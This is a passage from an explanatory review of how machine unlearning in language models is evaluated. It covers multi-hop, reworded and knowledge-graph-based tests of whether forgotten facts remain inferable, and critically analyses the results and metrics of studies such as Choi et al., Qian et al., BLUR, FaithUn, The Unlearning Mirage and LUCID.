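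The settings tested were also widely spaced. On Llama3-8b, Wu and colleagues tried 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps of GA and NPO. If a model forgot too little after 8 steps and far too much after 16, the results don't show what happened in between. This may be why NPO's two results look inconsistent, with a recall of only 0.44 when accuracy had to be at least 0.8, but an accuracy of 0.74 when recall had to be at least 0.8. "Who's Harry Potter" had a different problem, because it lowers a word's probability only if the overfitted copy has raised it. Other answers therefore stay as they were, even with a multiplier of 100 million.

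The latest version of the paper renames the benchmark Eval-DU and adds Success-DU, a measure of whether deep unlearning has succeeded. This measure is closer to the definition of deep unlearning than a recall threshold of 0.8. The new version also tests one-step deductions using real-world facts from MQuAKE, the knowledge-editing dataset. The conclusion is still that current methods either fail to unlearn deeply or remove too many unrelated facts. But neither dataset tests long deductions from real facts, because the MQuAKE deductions take only one step and the longer ones in Eval-DU are about fictional people.

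### Do the results apply to real facts in current models?

The models in the original experiment are old and small. The newest, Llama3-8b, dates from 2024, and GPT2-XL dates from 2019. Their exact scores are therefore weak evidence of what a current model would lose. But the target fact can still be deduced in a model of any size if the facts that imply it remain.

Invented facts suit this kind of test because the researchers know exactly what each model learned and can compute the closure. But a fact learned in a short round of fine-tuning may not behave like one absorbed during pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. Research listed by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, found that current unlearning methods left much of what models had learned in pretraining recoverable. Fine-tuning an unlearned model on some accessible facts restored 88% of its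 earlier accuracy. The research also suggests that tests on fine-tuned facts may make unlearning look more robust than it is. Facts that appear often in pretraining text are harder to remove than rare ones, and a dataset of equally rehearsed facts cannot show this difference.

This suggests that supporting facts would be harder to remove from real knowledge than from EDU-RELAT. The damage to other knowledge is harder to predict. Recently taught facts may be unusually fragile, since AlphaEdit damaged newly learned contracts far more than older knowledge in an experiment by Li and colleagues. If they are, some of the roughly 190 lost facts would have survived in a model that had learned them in pretraining.

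A model can fail on one form of a question and still have the knowledge. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) compared a narrower evaluation with a more comprehensive one and found that every method it tested caused less forgetting, and more damage to the knowledge to be kept, than the narrower evaluation had indicated. Results also depend on how the model produces its answers. Many evaluations use greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most probable next word. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues found that models that seemed to have forgotten sensitive information under greedy decoding reliably revealed it when they sampled their answers, which allows less probable words to be chosen.

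Such hidden knowledge affects both measures of deep unlearning. If the model still has a supporting fact that the test counts as lost, measured recall is too high, and the target may be deducible even when measured recall is 1. If the model still has a fact outside the minimal set that the test counts as lost, measured accuracy is too low. Errors in recall are more serious for anyone who wants the target to stay secret, because one surviving premise can be enough to restore a derivation.

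### Who does the deducing?

The 48 rules have no exceptions, and the definition does not easily accommodate a rule that is right nine times out of ten. It has to treat the very good guesses such a rule allows either as harmless, by leaving the rule out, or as certain, by including it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* instead attaches confidence scores to facts and uses a language model to judge what someone could infer from them.

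Wu and colleagues also make a more basic assumption by computing the closure outside the model, as if the user had extracted every remaining fact, knew every rule and never made a mistake. Most users are less capable. The definition also treats users alike whether or not they already suspect the forgotten fact. A user who suspects that Wyatt is Camila's child can confirm it with two questions. A user who has never heard of Wyatt can get from Camila to Xavier but then needs the name of Xavier's child, which the model may be unable to supply if it learned the relationship only as an answer to questions about Wyatt.

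The outsider is also too weak in one respect, because the closure contains only what follows from the model's own facts, while a real outsider has other sources. If the local paper reported Camila's wedding, removing the target and the marriage from the model achieves little, because a reader who knows about the marriage can get the name of Wyatt's father from the model and deduce the target. Removing the target and the fact about Wyatt's father would protect Camila better, unless the paper also named him. Both sets have a recall of 1, so a developer needs to know what other people already know to choose between them.

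## Do unlearned models still answer multi-hop and reworded questions?

Wu and colleagues compute what an outsider could deduce from the facts a model retains. More commonly, researchers question the unlearned model itself. They write a fixed set of questions, some that reword the target fact and others that combine it with a second fact, and count how many the model still answers correctly. The results usually suggest that forgetting was shallow. But a model can reach the right answer without the target fact, or fail because unlearning damaged its general abilities.

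### Chains with a missing link

In 2024, Choi and colleagues ran one of the first tests of this kind. They took MQuAKE's chains of facts, ignored the edits, and had models forget some of the original facts, 523 in the main experiment. A typical multi-hop question used two or three facts, one of which the model was supposed to have forgotten. For example, one question asks for the continent of the country that the rugby club Castres Olympique comes from. A model that no longer links the club to France should be unable to answer it.

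The main measure is how often a model ranks the correct answer first, which can detect knowledge that the model's written answers don't show. Before unlearning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ranked the correct answer first for 98.1% of the multi-hop questions, but its written answers contained on average only 29.2% of the correct wording. The table shows the percentage of correct answers ranked first, before and after NPO with ordinary training on the retain set. Phi-3.5-Mini is a smaller model from Microsoft.

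| Model and questions | Forget set, before | Forget set, after | Retained facts, before | Retained facts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, single-hop | 99.2 | 66.8 | 98.9 | 94.4 |
| Llama, multi-hop | 98.1 | 90.0 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Phi, single-hop | 89.1 | 36.6 | 87.7 | 73.3 |
| Phi, multi-hop | 81.4 | 88.5 | 81.5 | 90.2 |

Llama's 90.0% on multi-hop questions looks like massive leakage, but the model had not forgotten most of the facts in the first place. It still ranked the correct answer first for 66.8% of them when asked directly. For about two thirds of the chains, then, no link was missing, and a correct answer is what anyone should expect. Only the other 23 percentage points need a different explanation. (This assumes that the multi-hop questions draw about equally on all the forgotten facts, which is only roughly true.)

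Phi gives better evidence because it forgot more. It ranked the correct answer first for only 36.6% of the target facts but for 88.5% of the multi-hop questions that depend on them. On the same assumption, Phi answered at least half of the multi-hop questions correctly while failing the direct question about the target fact each one depends on.

The change in accuracy on retained facts shows how much a model changed for reasons unrelated to the forget request. Llama's accuracy on single-hop questions fell about 28 points further on the forget set than on retained facts, but on multi-hop questions it fell only about 5 points further. For Phi, the differences were 38 points and less than 2. At least by this measure, forgetting a fact evidently had little effect on questions that were supposed to depend on it.

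After unlearning with NPO, the share of correct wording in Phi's written answers fell from 52.6% to 26.9% on multi-hop questions from the forget set. It also fell from 53.8% to 31.9% on retained multi-hop questions, so most of the change was general damage, and the forget-set scores alone would exaggerate how much multi-hop knowledge NPO removed. Larger forget sets had a similar effect. When Choi and colleagues increased the number of facts to forget from 104 to 1,046, accuracy fell on both the corresponding multi-hop questions and the retained ones.

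The choice of facts may also matter. Choi and colleagues excluded from the forget set any fact that appeared in more than two multi-hop questions. Their test therefore covers facts with few connections in the dataset, and provides less evidence about facts on which many others depend. In RippleEdits, ROME did worst on the consequences of editing such facts.

### Six ways to ask indirectly

A chain is only one way to combine facts. In August 2026, Qian and colleagues tested six logical forms. Most of the examples below come from their questions about MQuAKE facts or the Harry Potter books, with some wording changed.

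| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Chain (hypothetical syllogism) | On which continent did Louis Joseph hold citizenship? |
| General rule (modus ponens) | What is Harry Potter responsible for as a Quidditch Seeker? |
| Negated rule (modus tollens) | Every student of Dumbledore learns advanced magic, and X does not. What follows? |
| Elimination (disjunctive syllogism) | The Minister for Magic is either Fudge or Scrimgeour, and it isn't Scrimgeour. Who is it? |
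| Alias (Leibniz's law) | Which school did Tom Riddle attend? (The forgotten fact is about Voldemort, his later name.) |
| Shared property (conjunctive composition) | What do Hedwig and Pigwidgeon have in common? (Both are owls.) |

The MQuAKE part has 500 questions of each form. Because models find some forms harder than others even before unlearning, Qian and colleagues measure the relative loss:

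forget quality = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning ÷ accuracy before unlearning).

Forget quality is 100% if the model gets every question wrong, 0% if its accuracy has not changed, and negative if it became more accurate. The original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct correctly answered 82.9% of the single-hop MQuAKE questions and 65.8% of the multi-hop ones, so a forget quality of 72.0% on single-hop questions would reduce its accuracy on them to about 23%.

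Qian and colleagues compared six unlearning methods. GA, NPO and task vectors are familiar from earlier tests. RMU disturbs the model's internal representations of the text to be forgotten. PALU evens out the probabilities of the likeliest words near the start of a sensitive answer, and attention shifting reduces the model's attention to important words in the forget set. These are the forget-quality scores for Llama:

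| Method | Direct | Chain | General rule | Negated rule | Elimination | Alias | Shared property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 72.0 | 82.8 | 76.7 | 88.6 | 33.3 | 69.1 | 74.7 |
| NPO | 71.9 | 60.6 | 63.0 | 26.8 | 31.4 | 59.9 | 44.3 |
| Task vectors | 59.0 | 63.5 | 52.7 | 27.6 | 34.9 | 39.8 | 69.4 |
| PALU | 21.0 | 11.3 | −26.0 | 14.6 | 78.6 | 76.0 | 80.6 |
| RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 6.8 | 10.6 | 81.3 | 81.6 | 87.9 |
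| Attention shifting | 5.8 | −16.3 | −54.8 | −43.9 | 71.0 | 61.5 | 72.5 |

Chained questions did not consistently reveal more than direct ones. With GA on Llama, forget quality was higher on chains (82.8) than on direct questions (72.0). Qian and colleagues also tested Alibaba's 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. Across the three models and six methods, forget quality was higher on chains in 8 of 18 combinations and lower in the other 10. Choi and colleagues found a much stronger pattern with chains from the same source.

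On all three models, GA, NPO and task vectors had their lowest or second-lowest scores on elimination questions. With task vectors on Qwen3-32B, for example, forget quality was 69.0 on direct questions but 31.6 on elimination. Qian and colleagues conclude that tests limited to direct and chained questions can substantially overestimate how well a method works.

Some of the sample questions can be answered without the forgotten fact. A reader who has never heard of Dumbledore can conclude that X is not his student, because the question supplies both premises. The same is true of an elimination question that names the candidates. The question about Harry's duties as a Seeker already states that he is a Seeker, so it tests only whether the model knows what Seekers do. Qian and colleagues checked that each question breaks down into the intended facts and has a single answer, but those checks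 would not catch a question that reveals its own answer.

On Qwen3-14B, PALU had a forget quality of 80.4 on direct questions but −0.9 on negated rules. If most of the negated-rule questions resemble the example, the low score may only mean that the model can still reason from premises it is given, as it should, rather than that it has a serious leak. By the same logic, GA's 88.6 on Llama's negated-rule questions may be a sign of broken reasoning.

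The last three rows of the Llama table are also hard to interpret as forgetting. After attention shifting, the model answered direct questions almost as well as before, so there were few forgotten facts for other questions to reveal. Its large gain on general-rule questions is strange, but it isn't evidence that forgotten facts survived. Its score of 72.5 on shared properties doesn't show that it forgot those properties, because it could still state most of the facts when asked directly. It may instead have become worse at that type of question.

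The paper also reports PALU's forget quality inconsistently. In discussing the trade-off between forgetting and general ability, Qian and colleagues say that PALU halved Llama's score on a test of general reasoning and reached a forget quality of 93.0 on MQuAKE. But none of PALU's seven scores in the Llama table is above 80.6. The differences between question forms are large enough to take seriously, but small differences between methods probably aren't.

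### Rewording the question, or sharing its answer

Alias questions are the closest of the six forms to a simple rewording. For GA, NPO and task vectors, forget quality was 3 to 22 points lower on aliases than on direct questions in eight of nine cases. Forgetting mostly carried over to the other name, but not completely.

A model can stop answering reworded questions about a fact without having lost the fact. Suppose a developer wants it to forget that Tom Cruise is American. One crude solution is to make "United States" an unlikely answer to any question. The model will then fail the original question and every rewording of it, but it will also fail to say which country Andy Warhol was from. And since "North America" is no less likely an answer than before, the model may still name the continent of Tom Cruise's country.

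Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *FaithUn*, designed a benchmark to detect this shortcut. It is built on Wikidata facts about 200 famous people, with 19 relations, and has four kinds of question:

- 664 base questions, such as Tom Cruise's nationality
- 1,992 reworded questions, three for each base question
- 1,714 multi-hop questions, such as the continent of Tom Cruise's country
- 4,671 questions about other subjects that have the same answer, such as Andy Warhol's nationality

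The benchmark treats each question as a set of triples. If that set includes any triple the model was told to forget, the model should fail the question. If it includes none, the model should still answer it. Yang and colleagues call a method superficial if it breaks either rule, which is broader than the usual sense of removing the target fact alone. They conclude that existing methods do not meet this standard. (They also propose a method of their own, which updates only selected neurons.)

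The multi-hop score takes general damage into account. Let F be the model's accuracy on multi-hop questions that depend on forgotten facts, and T its accuracy on multi-hop questions that do not. The score is the average of 100 − F and T, which is the same as

50 + (T − F) / 2.

The score depends only on the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of question, so a model that still answers everything scores 50, as does a model that answers nothing. For Choi and colleagues' Llama results, this formula gives 52.7 for NPO with retain training, which had accuracies of 90.0% and 95.4%, and 51.3 for GA without retain training, which had accuracies of 10.3% and 12.9%. The scores are close because neither model forgot selectively, although the first kept nearly all its multi-hop knowledge and the second lost nearly all of it.

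Yang and colleagues use ordinary questions to train models to forget but multiple-choice questions to test them, reasoning that seeing the options makes it easier for a model to retrieve what it knows. This makes the test stricter but the score harder to interpret. With three options, a model that had forgotten the fact but kept all its other multi-hop knowledge would still guess right a third of the time and score about 83. A model that avoided the correct option every time could score 100, even though it would need to retain some trace of the fact to do so. A user who noticed this pattern could rule out every option the model chose.

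UGBench, the benchmark in *Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025), divides the indirect questions differently, into four types for each target: a rewording, a question with the subject replaced, one that takes a step of reasoning, and one with the relation reversed. Only the reasoning question clearly does more than ask for the target in another form, so its results are best reported separately.

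### When the mention of a forgotten topic is enough

Multi-hop questions mix things the model should forget with things it should keep. If the model gets one wrong, it may lack the forgotten fact, or it may fail on any question that mentions a forgotten topic. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) tested the second possibility with a benchmark called BLUR.

BLUR puts two unrelated questions into one prompt, so the model doesn't have to reason from one to the other. For example, one question is about what Harry Potter sees in the Mirror of Erised, which the model should have forgotten, and the other is about the name of Iorek Byrnison's kingdom in the *His Dark Materials* novels, which it should still know. The table shows how much of the original model's answer to the retained question reappears in the unlearned model's response, on a scale from 0 to 1.

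| Topic to forget | Method | Retained question alone | Both questions together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | GA | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Harry Potter | NPO | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Hazardous biology and computer security | GA | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Hazardous biology and computer security | NPO | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Famous people | GA | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Famous people | NPO | 0.19 | 0.05 |

The score fell by at least half in every row. Adding a penalty to keep the model close to its original behaviour on retained material made little difference. One model that had unlearned hazardous biology could give a garbled but recognisable statement of Euler's theorem. When the prompt also included a question about norovirus, its response omitted the theorem and ended in a string of hash signs.

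Hu and colleagues do not give the original model's score on the joined questions, so part of the drop in score may come from the format, because a model that answers two questions at once may answer each more briefly. On a separate measure, the original model's text became less predictable when the hazardous-knowledge questions were joined to others, but its predictability hardly changed for questions about Harry Potter or famous people. Format alone is therefore a less convincing explanation for the drop on those two topics.

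A second test in BLUR takes questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and replaces one wrong option with an unrelated term from the forget set. A question about abstract algebra might have the name of a viral protein as one of its four options. An option so clearly out of place should make the question easier. Accuracy changed by less than two points with GA, NPO and most of the other methods, but fell from 61.0% to 49.7% with RMU.

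These models failed questions they were supposed to still answer, even though the questions didn't depend on a forgotten fact. The same thing can happen in a multi-hop test. After RMU, a model might fail to name the continent of Tom Cruise's country because his name disrupts it, even though it retains his nationality. Most of these benchmarks would count that failure as successful forgetting, but the model might still give his nationality correctly when a question refers to him only indirectly.

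### How much of the leakage is real?

Some answers are easy to guess, because there are few inhabited continents and a name such as Louis Joseph already suggests Europe. In the Castres Olympique example, the original Llama gave the wrong country, the United Kingdom, but the right continent, Europe. After GA with retain training, the model gave France and then Europe. This response is clear evidence of a leak, because the model had been trained to forget the link to France. A test that scores only the final answer marks both responses correct.

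Guessing also limits how high forget quality can go. If Llama lost every target fact but could still guess the answers to 40% of the multi-hop questions, its forget quality would be only about 39% (1 − 40/65.8), because its accuracy before unlearning was 65.8%. Guessing 40% correctly is plausible for questions about continents but very unlikely for questions about birthplaces. A tester could estimate the rate of correct guesses by asking each question with the name removed, such as "Which continent is this rugby club's country in?", or by testing a model that never learned the facts.

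A model may also have learned the answer as a single fact, since articles about Elon Musk, for example, often mention both Tesla and his birth in Pretoria. This could explain Phi's high multi-hop accuracy in the experiment by Choi and colleagues, but so could guessing. A third possibility is that Phi still had the linking fact that NPO was meant to remove, but NPO had made it harder to retrieve with a direct question. The accuracy figures are not enough to tell which explanation is correct. For someone who wants the target kept secret, only the third is clearly a problem, although a memorised combination can sometimes reveal the target.

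Memorised combinations of facts and easily guessed answers are both worse problems for questions about famous people, because more has been written about them. The TOFU dataset avoids memorised combinations by using 200 invented authors, since no articles about them exist, but their names can still make some answers easy to guess.

General damage to a model creates the opposite error, making forgetting look more complete than it is. GA's forget quality of 82.8 on Llama's chained questions might mean that the model lost the targeted facts and everything built on them. It might equally mean that GA damaged the model's ability to combine facts, which chained questions require and direct ones do not. Forget quality cannot distinguish these explanations because it only compares a model with its own earlier performance on the same questions. A matching set of chained questions built entirely from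 retained facts could distinguish them, as in the tests by Choi and colleagues and Yang and colleagues.

A simpler check is to ask the model to write out its reasoning. If it names France as a step toward the answer "Europe", it still has the forgotten link. If it names the United Kingdom or gives no reason, a correct answer is much weaker evidence that the link remains. This check would miss some cases, since written steps do not always match how a model reached its answer. But it would identify the cases in which the model states the forgotten fact outright, which matter most to the person who asked for its removal.

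## How do knowledge graphs help to test forgetting?

A knowledge graph is a network of triples in which each person, place or thing is a point and each fact is a labelled link between two points. A fixed list of test questions covers only what its makers thought to ask, and the model may never have known some of the answers. With a graph, a tester can start from the person or fact to be forgotten, follow the links outward, and turn each route into a question. The tester also knows how many facts each question combines and which facts no question has covered yet.

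Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *From Chaos to Clarity*, measured how much a fixed list of questions can leave out. They examined MUSE, a benchmark that uses 100 questions to test whether a model has forgotten either a collection of news articles or the Harry Potter books. They extracted triples from the texts and counted a triple as covered if MUSE's questions mention both things it connects. By this measure, MUSE covers 193 of 24,763 triples from the news articles (0.8%) and 2,922 of 41,123 from the books (7.1%). These figures overstate coverage, because a question can mention both Harry Potter and Hogwarts without asking how they are connected.

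A short list of questions can give a fair estimate of how much a model has forgotten only if it covers a random sample of the facts, and MUSE's questions do not. Even a perfect sample would miss most of the individual facts that the model still reveals.

### A map of what the model knows about Stephen King

Shah, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unlearning Mirage*, build the graph from the model's own answers. Suppose a developer wants a model to forget the novelist Stephen King. Before unlearning, the tester does the following:

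1. Ask the model about King from several angles, such as his role in his field, his relationships and lesser-known details.
2. Have a language model turn the answers into triples, such as (Stephen King, wrote, The Shining).
3. Ask about the new names in those triples in the same way. *The Shining* leads to Jack Torrance, its protagonist.
4. Drop generic entries such as "books", and have the model rate how relevant each triple is to King. This helps to decide which facts count as part of the forget request.
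5. Merge aliases, by asking the model whether, for example, "Stephen King" and "Stephen Edwin King" are the same.
6. Follow the links to write questions that need one, two or three facts.

Without a limit, the third step would soon reach most of what the model knows. Shah and colleagues therefore shrink each new layer by a constant factor. If the first layer has b₀ entries, layer i has b₀ · αⁱ, where α is less than 1. With α at 0.8, graphs of depth one averaged about 58 entries in total, those of depth two 104, and those of depth three 141. Each graph took between 228 and 1,942 model calls to build, but a tester can reuse it for every unlearning method.

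| Facts needed | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| One | Who wrote *The Shining*? | Stephen King |
| Two | Who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance? | Stephen King |
| Three | Who is married to the author of the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance? | Tabitha King |

The same graph supplies questions that the model should still answer. "Who is the protagonist of *The Shining*?" is one fact away from the forgotten material, and "What was Jack Torrance's occupation?" is two facts away. A third kind of question checks whether the model can still apply the relation in a forgotten fact to someone else. For example, a model that has forgotten who King's wife is should still be able to name Jack Torrance's.

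### More survives at greater depth

Shah and colleagues applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, including GA, NPO, task vectors and a prompt that tells the model it no longer knows the person to be forgotten. These people came from RWKU, a benchmark with 13,131 questions about 200 celebrities. This table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the 12 methods, and the share of the original accuracy that remained.

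| Facts needed | Before unlearning | After unlearning | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 98.6 | 20.1 | 20.4 |
| Two | 97.2 | 27.0 | 27.8 |
| Three | 84.1 | 33.9 | 40.3 |

The surviving share roughly doubles from one fact to three. The 84.1% is puzzling, however, because Shah and colleagues write that they ask the unlearned model only questions that the original model answered correctly. If so, the original model should score 100% at every depth, and the surviving shares would be 20.1%, 27.0% and 33.9%, which still rise with depth.

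Accuracy also rose with depth for all 12 methods, and again on two other small models, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and IBM's Granite 3.2. Qian and colleagues found no such regular pattern with their chained questions.

A model might answer the question about Jack Torrance from a memorised link between Torrance and King, without using *The Shining*. That would be a problem if the test covered a single forgotten fact, but here the model was asked to forget everything about King, so it should have lost that link too.

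The two- and three-fact scores could understate how much knowledge of King remains, because neighbouring facts were damaged too. Accuracy fell from 98.9% to 61.7% on facts one step away from the forgotten material, and from 98.1% to 67.7% on facts two steps away. A model that no longer links Jack Torrance to *The Shining* may fail the two-fact question even though it can still name the book's author.

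The methods differed widely in how much they damaged adjacent facts. Accuracy on these facts was only 34.2% with the prompt and 44.6% with GA alone, but 73.8% when GA was combined with ordinary training on a retain set. ULD, which subtracts the predictions of an assistant model trained on the forget set, had the best overall balance between forgetting and retention. Its accuracy was 74.2% on adjacent facts and 11.2%, 18.7% and 28.1% on the one-, two- and three-fact questions.

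Shah and colleagues found that replacing the intermediate names in two-fact questions with aliases had a small effect. Average accuracy rose from 27.0% to 29.4%, with gains of 1.2 to 5.2 points across all 12 methods, while the original model's accuracy hardly changed. Having the model work through the question step by step made almost no difference.

### Does the graph find more than the old questions did?

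Shah and colleagues argue that fixed benchmarks create an illusion of successful forgetting, but their comparison with RWKU only partly supports this. For 11 of the 12 methods, RWKU's fixed questions gave a higher score for surviving knowledge than the graph's questions. After GA, for example, the model scored 39.6 on RWKU's questions and 24.8 on the graph's. The two scales are not equivalent, because RWKU includes adversarial prompts designed to bring out hidden knowledge. Still, a tester who relied on RWKU would not have concluded that these models had forgotten much.

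The two tests also ranked the methods similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.87. The graph adds control over depth and makes it possible to produce a test for almost any well-known person without writing questions by hand.

The contrast is sharper on MUSE's Harry Potter task, but less believable. After GA, the model scored zero on MUSE's own measures of remembered text and knowledge, yet still answered 26.4% of the graph's three-fact questions correctly. But it also scored zero on MUSE's measure of the knowledge it should have kept. A model with those scores should not be able to answer 84.3% of the graph's questions about relations, as this one supposedly did.

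The main results also cover few targets. Shah and colleagues averaged three runs, each of which removed 1% of the benchmark's targets. For RWKU, that is two celebrities per run, so the averages reflect at most six people.

### What could someone infer from the model's remaining facts?

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* tests what an outsider could infer from the facts a model still affirms. Unlike the work of Wu and colleagues, it uses no fixed rules and allows both facts and inferences to be uncertain.

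The definition treats a model's knowledge after unlearning as a graph, G, in which every fact has a confidence score. A judge, f, rates how strongly the graph supports the target fact, e. An unlearning method achieves "γ-knowledge unlearning" if

f(G, e) ≤ γ.

A target counts as forgotten if it is no more inferable than the bound γ. In the experiments, the judge scores inferability from 0 to 5, and a score of 3 or more means that someone could reasonably infer the target, so 2 would be a natural choice for γ. However, the main results are given as average changes in the score, not as the number of targets that fell below a bound.

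No one can list every fact a language model has learned, so the researchers extract only a supporting subgraph, which contains the facts on short routes from the target fact's subject to its object. They choose what to ask the model using YAGO3-10, a public graph of more than a million facts drawn largely from Wikipedia. Starting from the subject, they take every entity within three links in YAGO3-10 and ask the model whether each of the graph's 37 relations connects the two. They keep only the links the model confirms, repeat the process from each newly linked entity, and build the subgraph from the routes of up to three links that reach the object.

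### How sure does the model have to be?

For each possible fact, the model chooses between "Yes", "No" and "Unknown". The researchers measure its uncertainty by the entropy of the three probabilities:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p.

Entropy is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one answer and about 1.58 when it splits that probability equally among the three. A fact enters the subgraph if "Yes" is the most likely answer and the entropy is at most 1.

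The probability of "Yes" needed to meet this threshold depends on how the rest is divided between the other two answers. "Yes" needs only 50% if the rest falls on one of them, but about 77% if it is split evenly. The rule therefore accepts a fact with 55% on "Yes" and 45% on "No" (entropy 0.99), and rejects one with 70% on "Yes" and 15% on each of the others (entropy 1.18). Most people would say the model is surer of the second fact.

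These probabilities are of little use unless they match how often the model is right. The researchers checked this with 370 true and 370 false facts, then adjusted the probabilities by temperature scaling, which uses a single factor to raise or lower the model's confidence in all its answers. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.475 to 0.031 for Llama3-8B, whose confidence had been far too low, and from 0.083 to 0.067 for Qwen2.5-7B. However, unlearning changes a model's probabilities, so an adjustment that works for the original model may not work after unlearning.

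The researchers then give the subgraph to the judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, and instruct it to accept the listed facts as true, use no other knowledge and take each fact's uncertainty into account. To test the judge, they hid random parts of 50 subgraphs and compared its scores with those of three PhD students. The average scores correlated strongly.

When the judge and the student annotators disagreed, either could be wrong. One subgraph of 47 facts included the target fact itself. The judge scored the subgraph 5, but the annotators overlooked the fact and gave a score of 0. In other cases, the judge missed a multi-step route that the annotators had found.

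### Forgetting looks shallower with the supporting facts included

The researchers had each of the two models forget 200 facts. They tested five methods, changed either all the weights or only a small set of added ones, and presented the facts to forget as either sentences or multiple-choice questions. That makes 40 combinations across the two models. Their effectiveness score is the average relative fall in the judge's rating, so 1 means that nothing is left to infer and 0 means no change. The table gives a selection, in which only the last row comes from unlearning that changed all the weights.

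| Model, method and format | Target alone | With supporting facts | Neighbouring answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NPO, sentences | 0.181 | 0.010 | 98.9% |
| Llama, NPO, questions | 0.690 | 0.585 | 93.6% |
| Qwen, NPO, sentences | 0.389 | 0.244 | 94.3% |
| Qwen, GA, questions | 0.474 | 0.289 | 92.9% |
| Llama, GA with training on the retain set, questions | 0.956 | 0.904 | 17.5% |

In all 40 combinations, effectiveness was lower when the supporting facts were included. This is unsurprising, since extra facts seldom make a target harder to infer, so the size of the difference matters more. The researchers emphasise relative falls, which exceeded 30% in more than half of the combinations, but many of the scores were already close to zero. One fell by 74%, from 0.027 to 0.007, although the model had forgotten nothing at either score. Most of the absolute differences were smaller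 than 0.1.

Weak forgetting was the bigger problem. Among combinations that left at least 80% of the neighbouring answers unchanged, the highest effectiveness with supporting facts was 0.585.

The high scores elsewhere are partly due to the question format. A model trained to unlearn with "Yes", "No" and "Unknown" questions may become less likely to answer "Yes" to any question of that kind, and the test uses the same kind of question to measure what the model knows. Some models stopped giving any of the three answers. In the last row of the table, fewer than 1% of the original supporting facts could still be found, more likely because the model no longer answers the test questions properly than because it has deeply forgotten the facts.

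The examples of inference also vary in strength. After unlearning, one model no longer confidently affirmed that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto, but it still affirmed that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. Those two facts make the firm's involvement a good guess but don't prove it. In another example, a model "forgot" that Alexander Morten plays for the football club Wanderers but still affirmed that he works at Wanderers, which is closer to a rewording of the same question than to an inference.

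Results also depend on the entropy threshold. When the researchers required more confidence, fewer supporting facts qualified and forgetting appeared more effective. They therefore argue for including uncertain facts, since an adversary could use those too. Scores from studies with different thresholds are also not comparable.

### Facts that appear in both sets of documents

LUCID, a system by Jiang and colleagues, builds its graphs from documents, whereas the graphs described so far came from models. It extracts one graph from the text the model should forget and another from the text it should keep, then deletes from the first every triple that is also in the second. A language model then writes roughly four questions for each remaining fact, using the triple and the passage it came from.

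The deletion removed 31.7% of the news facts and 33.7% of the Harry Potter facts. A large overlap is expected for Harry Potter, because MUSE takes the text to keep from a fan wiki. Of the 2,922 Harry Potter facts that MUSE's own questions covered, only 473 remained. Apparently, the model was also supposed to keep most of the knowledge from the books that MUSE tested.

Including these shared facts in a test makes unlearning look worse than it is, because the method is meant to preserve them. Jiang and colleagues tested a version of GA with a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on the retained text. On the news articles, the unlearned model gave 13,298 exactly matching answers with the shared facts included and 3,702 without them. Based on the number of questions in each set, it answered about 17% of the questions on shared facts correctly and about 5% of the others.

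LUCID produced 69,609 questions for the news articles and 111,855 for the books. Jiang and colleagues stress that it detects over a hundred times as many cases of retained knowledge as MUSE, but most of that increase comes from asking hundreds of times as many questions. Comparing each model with its original is more informative. By exact matches, GA with the penalty kept 18 of the original model's 33 correct answers on MUSE's news questions (55%) and 3,702 of 4,688 on LUCID's (79%), so the longer test does indicate less forgetting.

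The original model gave an exact answer to only 4,688 of LUCID's news questions, or 6.7%. By that measure, the rest can't show whether unlearning removed anything. Shah and colleagues' rule of asking only questions the original model could answer would make the test much shorter without losing much.

The extraction also makes mistakes. In a manual check, 76% of the triples from the news articles and 61% of those from the books were accurate. The questions were better because the model that wrote them also saw the original passage. Their reference answers agreed with the source in 91% of cases for news and 84% for books. LUCID deletes only exact matches, so the test still includes shared facts that are worded differently in the two texts and facts that the retained text implies but never states. LUCID tests much more of the forget set than MUSE does, but no more deeply, because every question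 concerns a single fact.

### Not every graph question needs the forgotten fact

*How Well Do LLMs Unlearn Facts?*, a 2025 workshop paper by Dahal and Xiong, proposes a benchmark that takes facts from Wikidata and from ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge such as what objects are used for. The benchmark combines direct questions, paraphrases, multi-hop questions and checks on unrelated facts. It covers editing methods such as ROME and MEMIT as well as unlearning.

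To test whether a model has forgotten that Einstein won a Nobel Prize, they suggest asking which physicist who developed relativity won one. A model can identify Einstein from relativity alone, so this question doesn't test the forgotten fact, and some of the questions from Qian and colleagues have the same problem. A graph can guarantee that a route contains the target fact, but someone still has to check that the question can't be answered without it.

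The choice of graph matters too. In their later work on GONE, Dahal and colleagues use Wikidata for strict multi-hop tests and keep ConceptNet for secondary tests, because ConceptNet's relations are too ambiguous for questions to have one correct answer.

### Missing facts and false ones

Every graph is incomplete. Shah and colleagues built graphs from the model's own answers, and these reproduced only 78% of RWKU's questions and 66% of TOFU's. Wang and colleagues searched for supporting paths using only names from the model's explicit answers, and found at least one path for 76% of targets on one model and 91% on another. Adding names decoded from the model's inner layers raised these figures to 93% and 96%. A tester who reads only the answers could therefore miss every path to nearly a quarter of the first model's targets. Following links also produces mostly chains, which leaves out other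 kinds of reasoning, such as elimination.

Using a knowledge graph like YAGO avoids relying on what the model happens to mention, but the graph has gaps. It contains people with Wikipedia articles, so a private person such as Camila Flores would not be in it, and the search would have no starting point.

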